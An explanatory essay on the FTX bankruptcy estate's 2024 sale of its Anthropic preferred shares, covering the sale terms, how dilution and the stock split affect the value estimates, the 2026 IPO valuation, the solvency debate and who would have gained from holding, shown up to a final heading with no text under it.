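# Did the FTX bankruptcy estate sell its Anthropic shares too early?

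## What did the estate sell, when, and at what price?

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and cryptocurrency and traded them. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that speculated in cryptocurrency and bought stakes in young companies, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. FTX failed in November 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.34 billion. People still argue about the sale because the same shares were worth about $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of public trading in November 2026.

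"The estate" here means FTX and its affiliated companies in bankruptcy, under chief executive John J. Ray III, and later the trust that pays creditors. "The FTX block" means the 44,539,240 Anthropic preferred shares that the estate sold.

### How customers' money reached Anthropic

The investment went through Alameda's venture arm, Alameda Research Ventures, which was renamed Clifton Bay Investments after the bankruptcy and was the legal seller of the shares. A schedule to Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) dates the original deal with Anthropic to 5 October 2021, with amendments in March and April 2022. The deal was an "M-SAFE", a variant of the "simple agreement for future equity", in which an investor pays first and receives shares later. The resulting shares were Series B preferred stock. Preferred shares usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails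 or is sold.

Alameda bought the Anthropic shares for $500 million, using money from FTX's customers. Peter Easton, a professor who testified for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's fraud trial in October 2023, had traced each of Alameda's investments through bank records to the deposits that funded it. For several investments, he could say only that customers must have supplied most or some of the money, because other funds had passed through the same accounts. He did not qualify his finding on Anthropic in this way. He testified that $500 million of customer funds moved through several Alameda accounts that took customer deposits, then through one that held none, and on to Anthropic. He also showed the jury an internal message in which Bankman-Fried told staff to wire that sum. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried the following month.

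The investment first gave FTX 13.56% of Anthropic, but by January 2024 its stake had fallen to 7.84%, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*. FTX had not sold any shares in between. Its percentage fell because Anthropic issued new shares to other investors, in financings that included a $4 billion investment from Amazon, according to BTW Media. Despite this dilution, FTX's stake gained value because Anthropic's valuation rose faster than its share count.

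### The collapse and the petition date

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published an article that raised doubts about FTX's leadership, its handling of assets and its closeness to its sister companies. Customers rushed to withdraw their funds, and the exchange crashed within days. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware recounts these events in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, a 2024 ruling on the value of certain crypto tokens.

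FTX filed on 11 November 2022 under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company's managers or their replacements reorganise it or wind it down under a court's supervision. The law values claims as of the filing date, so a customer who had held one bitcoin at FTX had a claim to its dollar value on that day rather than to the bitcoin itself, and later price changes did not affect the claim. To apply this to millions of claims, the estate proposed a table that converted each digital asset into dollars, and Judge John Dorsey approved the method on 31 January 2024 for all but a few disputed tokens.

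The estate owed dollars, but much of what it owned was coins, company stakes and other property. Bankruptcy estates routinely turn such holdings into cash. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets them sell property with the court's permission, either by auction or privately to a chosen buyer. The law firm Goodwin (2024) says private sales are less common. For a private sale, unless the asset is minor, the seller has to show with evidence that a public process would probably not bring in more.

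### The first attempt, the motion and the objection

The estate had tried to sell the shares once before. It paused that attempt in June 2023, after bidders had spent months examining the investment, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Can Sell Near 8% Stake in AI StartUp Anthropic* (2024).

At the start of February 2024, the estate asked the court for permission to sell its Anthropic shares by auction or privately, and disclosed the exact size of the stake, 7.84%, The Block reported. Its lawyers redacted the "Reference Price" they planned to judge offers against, arguing that publishing it could discourage higher bids. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*, they asked for freedom to split up the stake and choose the date and method of each sale separately. The estate planned to time its sales around Anthropic's own fundraising. On 5 February, the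 judge granted its request for a shortened timetable.

On 16 February, four customers objected to the sale. Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024), joined by a company called Noia Capital, made two arguments in *Limited Objection*.

The first was about ownership. FTX's terms of service left title to the deposited assets with the customers. On that reasoning, the deposits never belonged to FTX, and what Alameda bought with them did not fully belong to FTX either. The customers were asking for a constructive trust, in which a court treats property bought with someone else's money as held for that person. Bankruptcy law lets an estate sell only its own property, so the estate would have had no right to sell the shares. The customers had sued over the ownership question two weeks earlier, and the court had not yet decided that case.

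Their second complaint was that the procedures would let the estate sell to an undisclosed buyer at an undisclosed price without telling customers. Customers would then lose the chance to make a "credit bid", in which a creditor with a lien on a property buys it by giving up part of the debt instead of paying cash. This argument depended on the first, since the customers could make such a bid only if they had a lien, or something like one, on the shares. If the judge allowed the sale anyway, they wanted advance notice and a separate account for the proceeds.

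They wrote that they did not want to block transactions that would "maximize the value of the Debtors' estates". They did not argue that the price would be too low or that the estate should wait.

The two sides settled the matter at the hearing on 22 February. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that the estate added language about creditors' rights to the proposed order. The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the judge that the estate was "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", and that the customers' claim to the Anthropic money was no different from their claim to any other proceeds. All of it was going into shared accounts. According to McCarter & English, the objectors' law firm, the new wording preserved any property interest in the sale proceeds by carrying it over to the seller's share of the master account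 that all the FTX companies used. The customers could therefore still argue later that the money was theirs, but they did not get a separate account, and the compromise did not decide who had owned the shares.

Judge Dorsey called the order "appropriate" and approved it, and the written version followed on 29 February. The estate already held $6.4 billion in cash, according to Bloomberg News' *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024), and the Anthropic shares looked likely to add more than $1 billion.

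### Two sales at the same price

The estate signed the first sale on 22 March 2024. It agreed to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $30.0045 a share in cash, or $884.1 million in total.

More than half went to ATIC Third International Investment Company, which bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links it to Mubadala, an investment company tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, a New York trading firm, bought 3,332,833 shares, about 7% of the whole block, for a few dollars short of $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity paid $45 million, and the venture firm HOF Capital paid $30 million. Other buyers included investment vehicles set up by Forge and Hiive, which run marketplaces for shares in private companies, and one individual, Craig Falls, who paid $20 million. The Ford Foundation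 paid $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million.

Under the contract, the estate could keep soliciting offers until the court approved the sale. If someone offered more per share, the estate could reduce the existing buyers' allocations to make room, but those buyers could keep their allocations by raising their own price. The estate could also withdraw if its directors concluded that going ahead might breach their duties. The buyers took the shares "as is". They accepted that the estate might know things about Anthropic that they did not, and they gave up the right to sue over it.

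Anthropic's shares did not trade on any exchange in 2024, and buyers of the FTX block had to accept restrictions on them. Clifton Bay Investments' sale contract bound each buyer to Anthropic's existing shareholder agreements, including a right of first refusal and co-sale agreement and a voting agreement. A right of first refusal typically lets the company or its existing investors buy shares on the terms an outsider has offered, and a co-sale right lets other holders join in a sale. A voting agreement commits shareholders to vote in agreed ways on matters such as who sits on the board. The sale contract does not set out the terms of these agreements, so it does not establish how much of a vote the shares carried. The estate could not simply sell to the highest bidder, because the closing papers included an agreement with Anthropic and whatever consent the shareholder agreements required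 from it. The court's order could remove creditors' liens on the shares, but these restrictions stayed in place.

The second sale covered the remaining 15,073,349 shares. The estate filed the agreement on 31 May 2024, with proceeds of about $452.3 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, bought 4.5 million shares for $135 million, and more than twenty other funds took part, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024). Damac, a Dubai property group, also bought shares. Some creditors again argued that the shares should benefit FTX's customers. Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* notes that the price had not changed since March.

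| Agreement | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds | Largest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | 29,465,891 | $30.0045 | $884.1 million | ATIC, $500 million |
| Filed 31 May 2024 | 15,073,349 | about $30 | $452.3 million | G Squared, $135 million |
| Both | 44,539,240 | about $30 | $1,336.4 million | ATIC |

The original $500 million investment works out to about $11.23 a share across the whole block. The estate sold at about 2.7 times that price, for a gain of about $836 million. The $800 million in the BeInCrypto headline is roughly this gain, not the total proceeds.

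### How the price compared with valuations in 2024

Selling 7.84% of Anthropic for $1.336 billion values the whole company at about $17 billion. When the judge approved the sale, the press had reported two other valuations. In December 2023 Reuters reported that Anthropic was seeking $750 million from investors at a valuation of $18.4 billion, as Unchained noted at the time. In February 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $15 billion, and Bloomberg News repeated that figure in its account of the hearing.

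The FTX block would have had a paper value of about $1.44 billion at an Anthropic valuation of $18.4 billion, and about $1.18 billion at a valuation of $15 billion. Paper value is the number of shares times a quoted or negotiated price, whether or not the holder could have sold at that price. The estate received roughly 7% less than the higher figure and 14% more than the lower one.

The comparison is approximate. The 7.84% figure dates from January 2024. If Anthropic issued more shares before the sales, the estate sold a slightly smaller percentage and the implied valuation was a little above $17 billion. The reported valuations also come from Anthropic's fundraising, in which investors buy new shares and can negotiate terms with the company. The estate's buyers got existing shares, with their restrictions, from a seller that promised almost nothing about the business. Buyers usually want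 a discount for such purchases, but any discount from the reported valuations was small.

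## How much more would the shares have been worth later?

Published estimates of what FTX's Anthropic shares would have been worth if the estate had kept them range from about $30 billion to $117.6 billion. Part of the spread is due to timing, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled during 2026. The rest arises because the highest estimates multiply the percentage of Anthropic that FTX held in early 2024 by a much later valuation of the whole company, even though that percentage would have shrunk by then.

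Counting shares instead gives $43.28 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, about 32 times what the estate received.

### Percentages and share counts

The percentage method multiplies FTX's 7.84% stake, often rounded to 8%, by Anthropic's later valuation. The share-count method multiplies the number of shares FTX held by the later price of one share. The two methods give the same result on the day the percentage is measured, but their results differ more each time Anthropic issues new shares.

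Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 each, and one investor owns ten of them. The company then sells another 100 shares at $1 each, which adds $100 in cash and raises its value to $200. The investor's ten shares are still worth $10 but are now 5% of the company. Multiplying the old 10% by the new valuation gives $20, twice the true value, because that figure includes $10 that other people put in.

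Anthropic raised money this way repeatedly after the estate sold. In September 2025, it announced that it had raised $13 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $183 billion, which includes the new cash (Anthropic, 2025). The new investors therefore got about 7% of the company. A holder with 7.84% who bought nothing in that round would have been left with about 7.3%, and larger rounds followed.

Stock splits also change the share count, but without harming existing holders. Anthropic split its shares ten for one in September 2026, so each preferred share in the FTX block would have converted into ten common shares, each worth a tenth as much. The split matters here only because prices from before and after it can't be compared without adjustment. The estate's $30.0045 a share in 2024 is equivalent to about $3.00 after the split.

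### The value on the first day of trading

Two days before its initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The final offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Debut Rally Fails to Lift Wall Street as Oil Climbs* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

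The shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that US indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

At that closing price, the calculation is:

- 44,539,240 preferred shares × 10 = 445,392,400 common shares
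- 445,392,400 × $97.17 = $43.28 billion

Subtracting the $1.34 billion that the estate received leaves a missed gain of about $41.9 billion on paper.

By then the block would have been about 3.4% of Anthropic, less than half of the 7.84% that FTX held in January 2024. The fall in Anthropic's share price allows a rough check. According to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the company lost about $500 billion of market value between its first trade and its low of $73.85 on 25 November. The price fell by $37.65 a share over that period, so Anthropic must have had about 13.3 billion shares. The FTX block's 445 million shares would be a little under 3.4% of that total.

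### Correcting the published estimates

The $117.6 billion figure appeared a month before the IPO, in EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). It is 7.84% of $1.5 trillion, the valuation that Reuters had reported investors were discussing. EconoTimes acknowledged in the text, but not in the headline, that the calculation ignored any later dilution. At 3.4%, the block would have been worth about $51 billion.

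Anthropic has since passed the valuation in that estimate. 快科技 reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, which values the company at about $1.6 trillion if it has 13.3 billion shares. At that price, the FTX block would be worth $53.9 billion, less than half of $117.6 billion.

The same article's estimate for another early investor seems to allow for dilution. Spark Capital, a venture firm, invested $75 million in 2023, when Anthropic was valued at about $5 billion. That would have bought roughly 1.5% of the company, which without dilution would be worth $22.5 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes estimates Spark's holding at $10.9 billion, about half as much. Spark may have sold some shares, but dilution alone could explain the gap. The article therefore overstates FTX's former stake relative to Spark's.

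Another estimate, of about $75 billion, applies 7.84% to the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Investors in that round paid $589.01 a share, according to Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*, so there is no need to guess at the dilution. At that price the block was worth $26.2 billion, about a third of the estimate.

That is only 2.7% of $965 billion, which looks odd next to the 3.4% in November, since FTX's percentage could hardly have risen. The likely reason is that the two valuations include different shares. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include every share that might come to exist, including those promised to employees, while the market value of a listed company usually includes only shares already issued. The share-count method avoids this problem too, because it doesn't use the company's total.

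The lowest published figure, about $30 billion, has the same flaw as the highest. It matches 8% of $380 billion, Anthropic's valuation when it raised money in February 2026, according to Caproasia. The block was probably worth between $10 billion and $15 billion then, but it is worth more than $30 billion now.

### The value at each date

The table gives all prices per preferred share before the split, so the IPO price of $83 appears as $830. The March 2025 price comes from Maginative's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*, which reports that Anthropic offered employees the same $56.09 a share that investors paid in that month's funding round.

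The table gives price ranges for September 2025 and February 2026, calculated from Anthropic's valuation. Dividing valuation by share price gives about 1.10 billion shares in March 2025 and 1.64 billion in May 2026. If the number of shares on the dates in between was between those two figures, the share price was within the range shown.

| Date | Event | Price per preferred share | Value of the FTX block | Multiple of 2024 proceeds | Percentage method (7.84%) |
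|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2024 | Estate's sales | $30.00 | $1.34 billion | 1 | $1.34 billion |
| March 2025 | Round at $61.5 billion | $56.09 | $2.50 billion | 1.9 | $4.8 billion |
| September 2025 | Round at $183 billion | $112–167 | $5.0–7.4 billion | 3.7–5.6 | $14.3 billion |
| February 2026 | Round at $380 billion | $232–347 | $10.3–15.4 billion | 7.7–11.6 | $29.8 billion |
| May 2026 | Round at $965 billion | $589.01 | $26.2 billion | 20 | $75.7 billion |
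| November 2026 | IPO price | $830.00 | $37.0 billion | 28 | about $86 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | First close | $971.70 | $43.3 billion | 32 | about $101 billion |
| 3 December 2026 | Close | $1,210.40 | $53.9 billion | 40 | about $126 billion |

BÖRSE ONLINE, a German financial magazine, reported that the shares rose more than 4% on 4 December, to another record close. At that price, the block would have been worth more than $56 billion.

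Most of the missed gain is recent. In March 2025, about a year after the estate signed its first sale, the block was worth $1.2 billion more than the estate had received for it. Even the percentage method values it at less than $5 billion on that date. At the September 2025 valuation the block was still worth less than $7.5 billion, so the claim that the estate gave up tens of billions of dollars became true only in 2026. More than half of the block's first-day value of $43.3 billion was added after the February 2026 round.

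The result also depends heavily on the day chosen. At its low on 25 November, the block was worth $32.9 billion. Eight days later it was worth $21 billion more, and that increase was almost 16 times the estate's entire proceeds.

### What paper value leaves out

All these values assume the estate could have sold 445 million shares at the quoted price on the day. It almost certainly could not have done so at the first close.

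One obstacle is the lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a set time after an IPO, often about six months. With a lock-up of that length, a holder would have to wait until May 2027 to sell and accept the price at that time. Some existing shareholders sold in the IPO itself at the offering price of $83, but they sold only 23.6 million shares in total, and the FTX block was 19 times as large.

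Lock-ups also affect the market price. When most of a company's shares can't be sold, buyers compete for the few that are available. 快科技 attributes part of the stock's volatility to this small supply of tradable shares. The price may fall when the restrictions end and more holders can sell. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, says insider sales and expiring lock-ups could decide whether the shares stay above $100.

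Even without a lock-up, selling this many shares would have pushed the price down. The block equaled 45% of all the shares sold in the largest IPO on record. 快科技 counted about 2.3 billion Anthropic shares traded in the first two weeks, so if the estate had sold the whole block in that time, it would have supplied nearly a fifth of the total volume. Large sellers usually accept a discount or spread their sales over months. A 10% discount from the first close would have cost the estate $4.3 billion, more than three times what it received in 2024, but would still have left it about $39 billion.

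The comparison also has to count the interest the estate could have earned on its money since 2024. At an assumed 5% a year, $1.34 billion would have earned about $170 million by November 2026, which is less than half of one percent of the missed gain of $41.9 billion. In March 2025, a year's interest of about $67 million would have offset a larger share, nearly 6% of the $1.2 billion the estate had missed by then.

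## Was selling in 2024 a mistake, given what was known then?

Little that anyone knew in the spring of 2024 suggests that $30 a share was a bad price. Selling every share within about ten weeks is harder to defend, because the estate already held billions of dollars in cash and did not start repaying creditors until February 2025. Critics often treat the price and the timing as a single issue, and Bankman-Fried also claims that FTX was never insolvent.

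### The critics

Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy administrators and expressed frustration over the sale in a New York Times interview published on 16 November 2026, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reported his remarks and wrote that the buyers had bought the shares at "firesale prices". The estate sold at a price close to the valuations of the time, which do not support that description.

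He had made a broader complaint to Mother Jones in a 2025 prison interview, estimating that FTX would have held at least $119 billion in assets "if the bankruptcy team had done nothing". FTX's Anthropic shares can have been only a small part of that sum, since they were worth less than $7.5 billion even at Anthropic's September 2025 valuation.

Commentators mostly regret the lost money without accusing anyone. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026), presents the story as Bankman-Fried's loss. Manuel (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History*, estimates that FTX's whole venture portfolio would be worth between $52 billion and more than $100 billion if the estate had kept it. Yet he concludes that Ray did his job and that the bankruptcy system is at fault.

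### Was FTX solvent all along?

Bankman-Fried blames the estate for more than one bad sale. He says FTX always owned more than it owed and only lacked time to turn its assets into cash, which would make the bankruptcy itself the mistake.

Law professors Ian Ayres and John Donohue, who disclosed that they were friends of Bankman-Fried's parents, set out the accounting behind this view in Project Syndicate in January 2024. They started from Ray's September 2023 report, which listed $6.7 billion of assets against $10.6 billion of liabilities. They argued that Ray had counted only cash and the most easily sold assets, and left out 416 venture investments and about 1,300 less liquid tokens. With those included, and with crypto prices up since August 2023, they thought the estate could repay everyone with interest and have billions left over.

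They expected the Anthropic shares to add roughly $2.5 billion. That figure matches the value of FTX's pre-dilution stake of 13.56% at an $18.4 billion valuation. The smaller stake FTX actually held would have added about $1.44 billion.

Their calculation also describes the estate in January 2024, after the price of Solana, its largest crypto holding, had risen fivefold. It can't show that FTX was solvent when it filed for bankruptcy fourteen months earlier. Bankman-Fried's lawyers do claim that FTX was solvent then. According to Mother Jones, they used data that prosecutors had presented at his trial to put FTX's net assets at nearly $15 billion when it failed. Ray has called the solvency claims "categorically, callously and demonstrably false".

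The jury never weighed the $15 billion figure, because the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, considered Bankman-Fried's ability to repay the money immaterial. At the sentencing in March 2024, Kaplan compared him to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence because he can pay some of it back. Kaplan said the rise in some of Alameda's investments was lucky for creditors but did not lessen the crime, as White recounts in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order on 12 June 2026, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026).

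In *Breaking My Silence* (2026), Sam Bankman-Fried's mother, Barbara Fried, rejects the comparison with theft. She argues that Alameda borrowed the customers' money, that FTX's terms of service apparently allowed this, and that the assets to repay it always existed. But customers who asked for their money in November 2022 could not get it, and the later rise in Anthropic's value does not change that.

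The solvency argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about the sale. Bankman-Fried maintains that he could have repaid customers in 2022 given time to sell investments. Anthropic was one of his best investments. If he had sold those shares to meet withdrawals, the sale would have come before the AI boom and probably raised much less than $1.34 billion.

### What creditors complained about in 2024

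The creditors who accused the estate of selling too cheaply in 2024 were talking about crypto tokens. Sunil Kavuri, one of the customers who had objected to the Anthropic sale that February, spoke at Bankman-Fried's sentencing six days after the estate signed its first Anthropic contract. He accused Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's law firm, of selling tokens called Sui and other assets at a loss. Judge Kaplan told him to take those points to the bankruptcy court.

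The Solana sale a week later caused more anger. *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the estate sold about two-thirds of its Solana tokens at $64 each while the market price was around $177. Louis d'Origny, an FTX customer who ran a platform for buying bankruptcy claims, said the estate should have sold gradually. Thomas Braziel, a broker of such claims, defended the discount as "just the market". Most of the tokens were locked, meaning holders could not trade them until a set date, so the estate could not have sold them for $177 that day.

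Anyone could see the discount at the time by comparing two prices, but the Anthropic sale had no such gap. No 2024 complaint that the Anthropic price was too low has turned up in the customers' February objection, reports of the hearing or White's account of Kavuri's speech. A creditor may have made one elsewhere, but it didn't become part of the dispute.

### The estate's reasons

In the February 2024 motion, the estate called a sale "good and sound business". It wrote, in a passage quoted by The Block, that the market for shares in young AI companies "can be volatile" and that the value of its Anthropic shares had changed a great deal since the petition date. The estate also said it might have only a short time to act when demand was high.

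Unchained reported that the estate also wanted to avoid further dilution if Anthropic raised more money. This is a weak reason to hurry, because when a company sells new shares at a fair price, the existing shares don't lose value.

Ray told Congress in December 2022 that he aimed to maximise value for customers and creditors, and that the venture portfolio might be worth only a fraction of its cost. Braziel told Mother Jones that when he met Ray a few months later and pointed out that the portfolio held valuable stakes, including Anthropic, Ray dismissed all of it in crude terms. The estate calls that account false. It says Ray thought only that certain investments were probably bad, and that he was right. Even if Braziel remembers the conversation correctly, Ray's opinion in 2023 did not lead to a cheap sale in 2024.

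Others have defended the sale more boldly than the estate did. Manuel writes that bankruptcy managers "are not paid to bet on the future of the AI industry". The estate's lawyer came close to saying this when he told the judge that the estate was selling everything and banking the money. But in the published passages of the motion, the estate based its case on volatility and timing. It did not claim there that it had a duty to avoid speculation, or that nobody could have foreseen Anthropic's growth.

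### What the judge had to decide

When a company in Chapter 11 wants to sell property outside its ordinary business, the court asks whether its managers have a sound business reason. It also checks that the price is fair, that interested parties were notified, and that the buyer is acting in good faith. If the sale meets this standard on the evidence available at the time, the judge does not substitute his own view of the investment for the managers', so Judge Dorsey did not have to predict Anthropic's share price.

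A sale can fail this test, as one did in *In re Lionel Corp.* (1983), which contains the test's best-known statement. Lionel, a bankrupt toy company, wanted to sell its 82% stake in a healthy electronics manufacturer, mainly because its creditors' committee insisted. A federal appeals court in New York blocked the sale, holding that the creditors' insistence was not a good enough reason. It told judges to consider, perhaps above all, whether an asset was rising or falling in value.

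A critic could have used that point against the FTX sale, since Anthropic's value had been rising. But Lionel still had a business to reorganise and shareholders who fought the sale, while FTX was liquidating, and nobody at the February hearing is reported to have argued that the shares would be worth more later. The estate gave a reason a court could accept, and Dorsey had no competing evidence about price. His approval shows that the sale was lawful and defensible, but not that selling everything at once was the best choice.

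### Did the estate need the cash?

The estate did not need the Anthropic money to pay its bills in March 2024. It held $6.4 billion in cash, and it made its first repayments eleven months later, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX missed out on $500 million after selling Anysphere's Cursor AI stake*. It could have held the shares through most of 2024 without delaying any payments.

However, the estate did not yet have enough money to repay creditors in full, which FTX's officials were already saying it would probably do. The $6.4 billion covered only about 60% of the $10.6 billion of liabilities in Ray's September report, and the rest had to come from assets that could still lose value. The Anthropic proceeds were worth almost 13 cents for each dollar of those liabilities. If the shares had collapsed, customers who had already lost access to their money would have borne the loss.

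This reasoning is stronger for the first sale than for the second. By the end of May the estate had agreed to sell $884 million of Anthropic shares and up to $1.9 billion of Solana. With the February cash, that made about $9.2 billion, and the estate still had other assets to sell. The remaining 15 million Anthropic shares brought in $452 million, or about four cents per dollar of claims. The estate could have kept them as a limited bet, and it had asked in its motion for the freedom to sell in portions. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, those shares would have been worth $14.6 billion.

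The estate kept a risky private holding in at least one other case. It had sued the investment firm K5 Global to recover about $700 million that K5 had received from Alameda. Manuel reports that they settled in January 2025 and that the estate kept an interest in K5's investments, which included SpaceX shares. He says K5 did not have the cash to repay, so the estate had less choice than it did with Anthropic. Still, the settlement shows that a bankruptcy estate can hold a stake in a private company for years if it has a reason to.

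Keeping a third of the block would therefore have been reasonable in May 2024, but selling it was reasonable too. Creditors would have borne the whole loss if the shares fell, while bankruptcy rules limited how much of a large gain they could receive.

### How likely did the gain have to be?

Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) calls the rise since the sale a 32-fold surge. A gain that large seems to make holding an easy decision, because even a small chance of it would have justified the risk. Suppose the shares had only two possible futures, the $43.28 billion of the first close or nothing at all. Holding breaks even with selling when the chance of success, *p*, satisfies:

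- *p* × $43.28 billion = $1.336 billion
- *p* = 3.1%

The estate could also have earned interest on the sale money. At 9% a year for two and a half years, $1.336 billion grows to about $1.66 billion, and the break-even chance rises to 3.8%. The break-even chance would be lower if the shares had kept some value after a failure.

The price of $30 a share already included the chance of a huge gain. Investors buy shares in young companies because a few of them rise many times in value, and they pay less than they otherwise would because many fail. A price of $30 is consistent with a chance of almost 4% that the shares would rise 32-fold, so the rise alone doesn't show that the price was too low. A critic who argues that the estate should have refused $30 because the chance was 5% would need evidence from 2024 for that higher figure. Jane Street, Fidelity and the other buyers had good reason to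 look for such evidence, and the first contract let the estate accept a higher offer until the court approved the sale. The second sale, two months later, was at the same price.

The 3% figure also depends on hindsight. In March 2025, a year after the decision to sell, the block was worth 1.9 times the sale proceeds. The same calculation with that value gives a break-even chance of about 53%.

Psychologists call this error outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey named it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with students. In one case, a doctor recommends heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. Some students read that the patient survived and others that he died, with all other details the same. Students rated the doctor's thinking higher when the patient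 lived. The students who were asked said outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

Baron and Hershey also had students judge gambles after learning what the rejected option would have paid. The students rated a choice as worse when the rejected option turned out well. The estate is in the same position, because selling made a profit of $836 million and looks bad only when compared with keeping the shares.

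The later share price would be fair evidence about the estate's judgment if the estate knew more than its critics do, for example from private Anthropic forecasts that pointed to enormous growth. None of the critics named here alleges that it had such forecasts.

### Would the critics have kept the other assets?

Anthropic was one of hundreds of FTX investments, and opinions about which sales were mistakes have changed with prices. In April 2023 the estate sold a stake in Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, back to the company's founders for the $200,000 that Alameda had paid. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. Manuel values the stake at 5% of that price, or $3 billion, without allowing for dilution. The true figure is lower, but the missed gain was still thousands of times the sale price.

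In the spring of 2025, CryptoSlate criticised the Cursor sale and put the missed profit at nearly $500 million. The same article listed Anthropic among the estate's better results. Yet at the price of Anthropic's March 2025 funding round, the estate had already missed about $1.2 billion on those shares, more than twice the Cursor figure.

In April 2024 the Solana tokens that the estate sold at $64 were worth up to $3.4 billion more on paper than it received. The sale looked disastrous when the price peaked at $293 in early 2025. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's first close, Solana was at $68.50, according to Basis Desk. A buyer who had kept the tokens until then would have gained 7% on the price in more than two and a half years, less than a savings account might have paid. Compared with holding, the sale that angered creditors most in 2024 had therefore cost them little by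 late 2026. The Anthropic sale, whose price drew no known complaint, had cost the estate about $42 billion on paper.

A defender of holding can reply that the estate didn't need to pick the winner, because if it had kept everything, Anthropic's gains would have covered the losses on the failures. Anthropic makes up $30 billion of Manuel's low estimate of $52 billion for the whole portfolio. Venture funds work this way, but their investors agree to wait years and accept that most of the companies may fail. FTX's customers hadn't agreed to that, and many thought they were only storing their assets on an exchange. Tareq Morad, a Canadian creditor, told Mother Jones, "FTX wasn't supposed to be part of the risk."

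## Who would have gained if the estate had kept the shares?

Customers would have received about an eighth of an extra $40 billion. Most of the rest would have gone to investors in FTX, because a bankruptcy plan pays creditors up to a limit and anything above that goes to those who rank below them. Customers could have received most of the gain only if a court had ruled that the Anthropic shares belonged to them, or if the estate had distributed shares instead of cash.

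### The order of payment

Judge Dorsey ruled that customers' claims would be valued as of the petition date, and he entered the ruling as a written order on 7 February 2024. This gave a customer with one bitcoin a claim for about $16,871, the price Circlo reports. The estate called sharing by petition-date value "a bedrock of bankruptcy law" in FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors' Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which explained the plan to creditors. Customers held different assets, including bitcoin, Solana and dollars, and a common date fixes each customer's share of money that may not cover every claim.

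FTX's *First Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024) sets out who gets paid in what order. Judge Dorsey confirmed a slightly later version on 8 October 2024 in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*, and found that the changes did not materially worsen anyone's treatment. Octus' *FTX Group Plan Proponents Support Confirmation of ‘Remarkable’ Plan* reported that every class of creditors and shareholders with a vote had accepted the plan.

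Money from Alameda's investments goes into what the plan calls the general pool. Simplified, the pool pays:

1. the costs of the case, $200 million in priority taxes, secured lenders and small business claims;
2. customers, other ordinary creditors and people who lent crypto to FTX, up to the petition-date value of their claims;
3. interest on those claims;
4. government claims that the plan moved behind the creditors, including a further $685 million for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS);
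5. holders of FTX's preferred shares;
6. investors with damages claims over their FTX shares, and then common shareholders.

Customers get 9% interest a year, but only if the estate has enough money left to pay it. Delaware applied that rate to debts before a court judgment, and it is nearly double the federal rate that secured lenders received.

The government agencies made the interest possible by agreeing to be paid after creditors. The largest of them was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and had sued FTX for fraud. The estate proposed that the CFTC do this and put whatever it collected into a "supplemental remission fund" for customers and crypto lenders. The CFTC settled in August 2024 for $8.7 billion in restitution, which payments under the plan count towards, and another $4 billion for the fund if enough money remains after creditors are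 paid.

### What creditors have received

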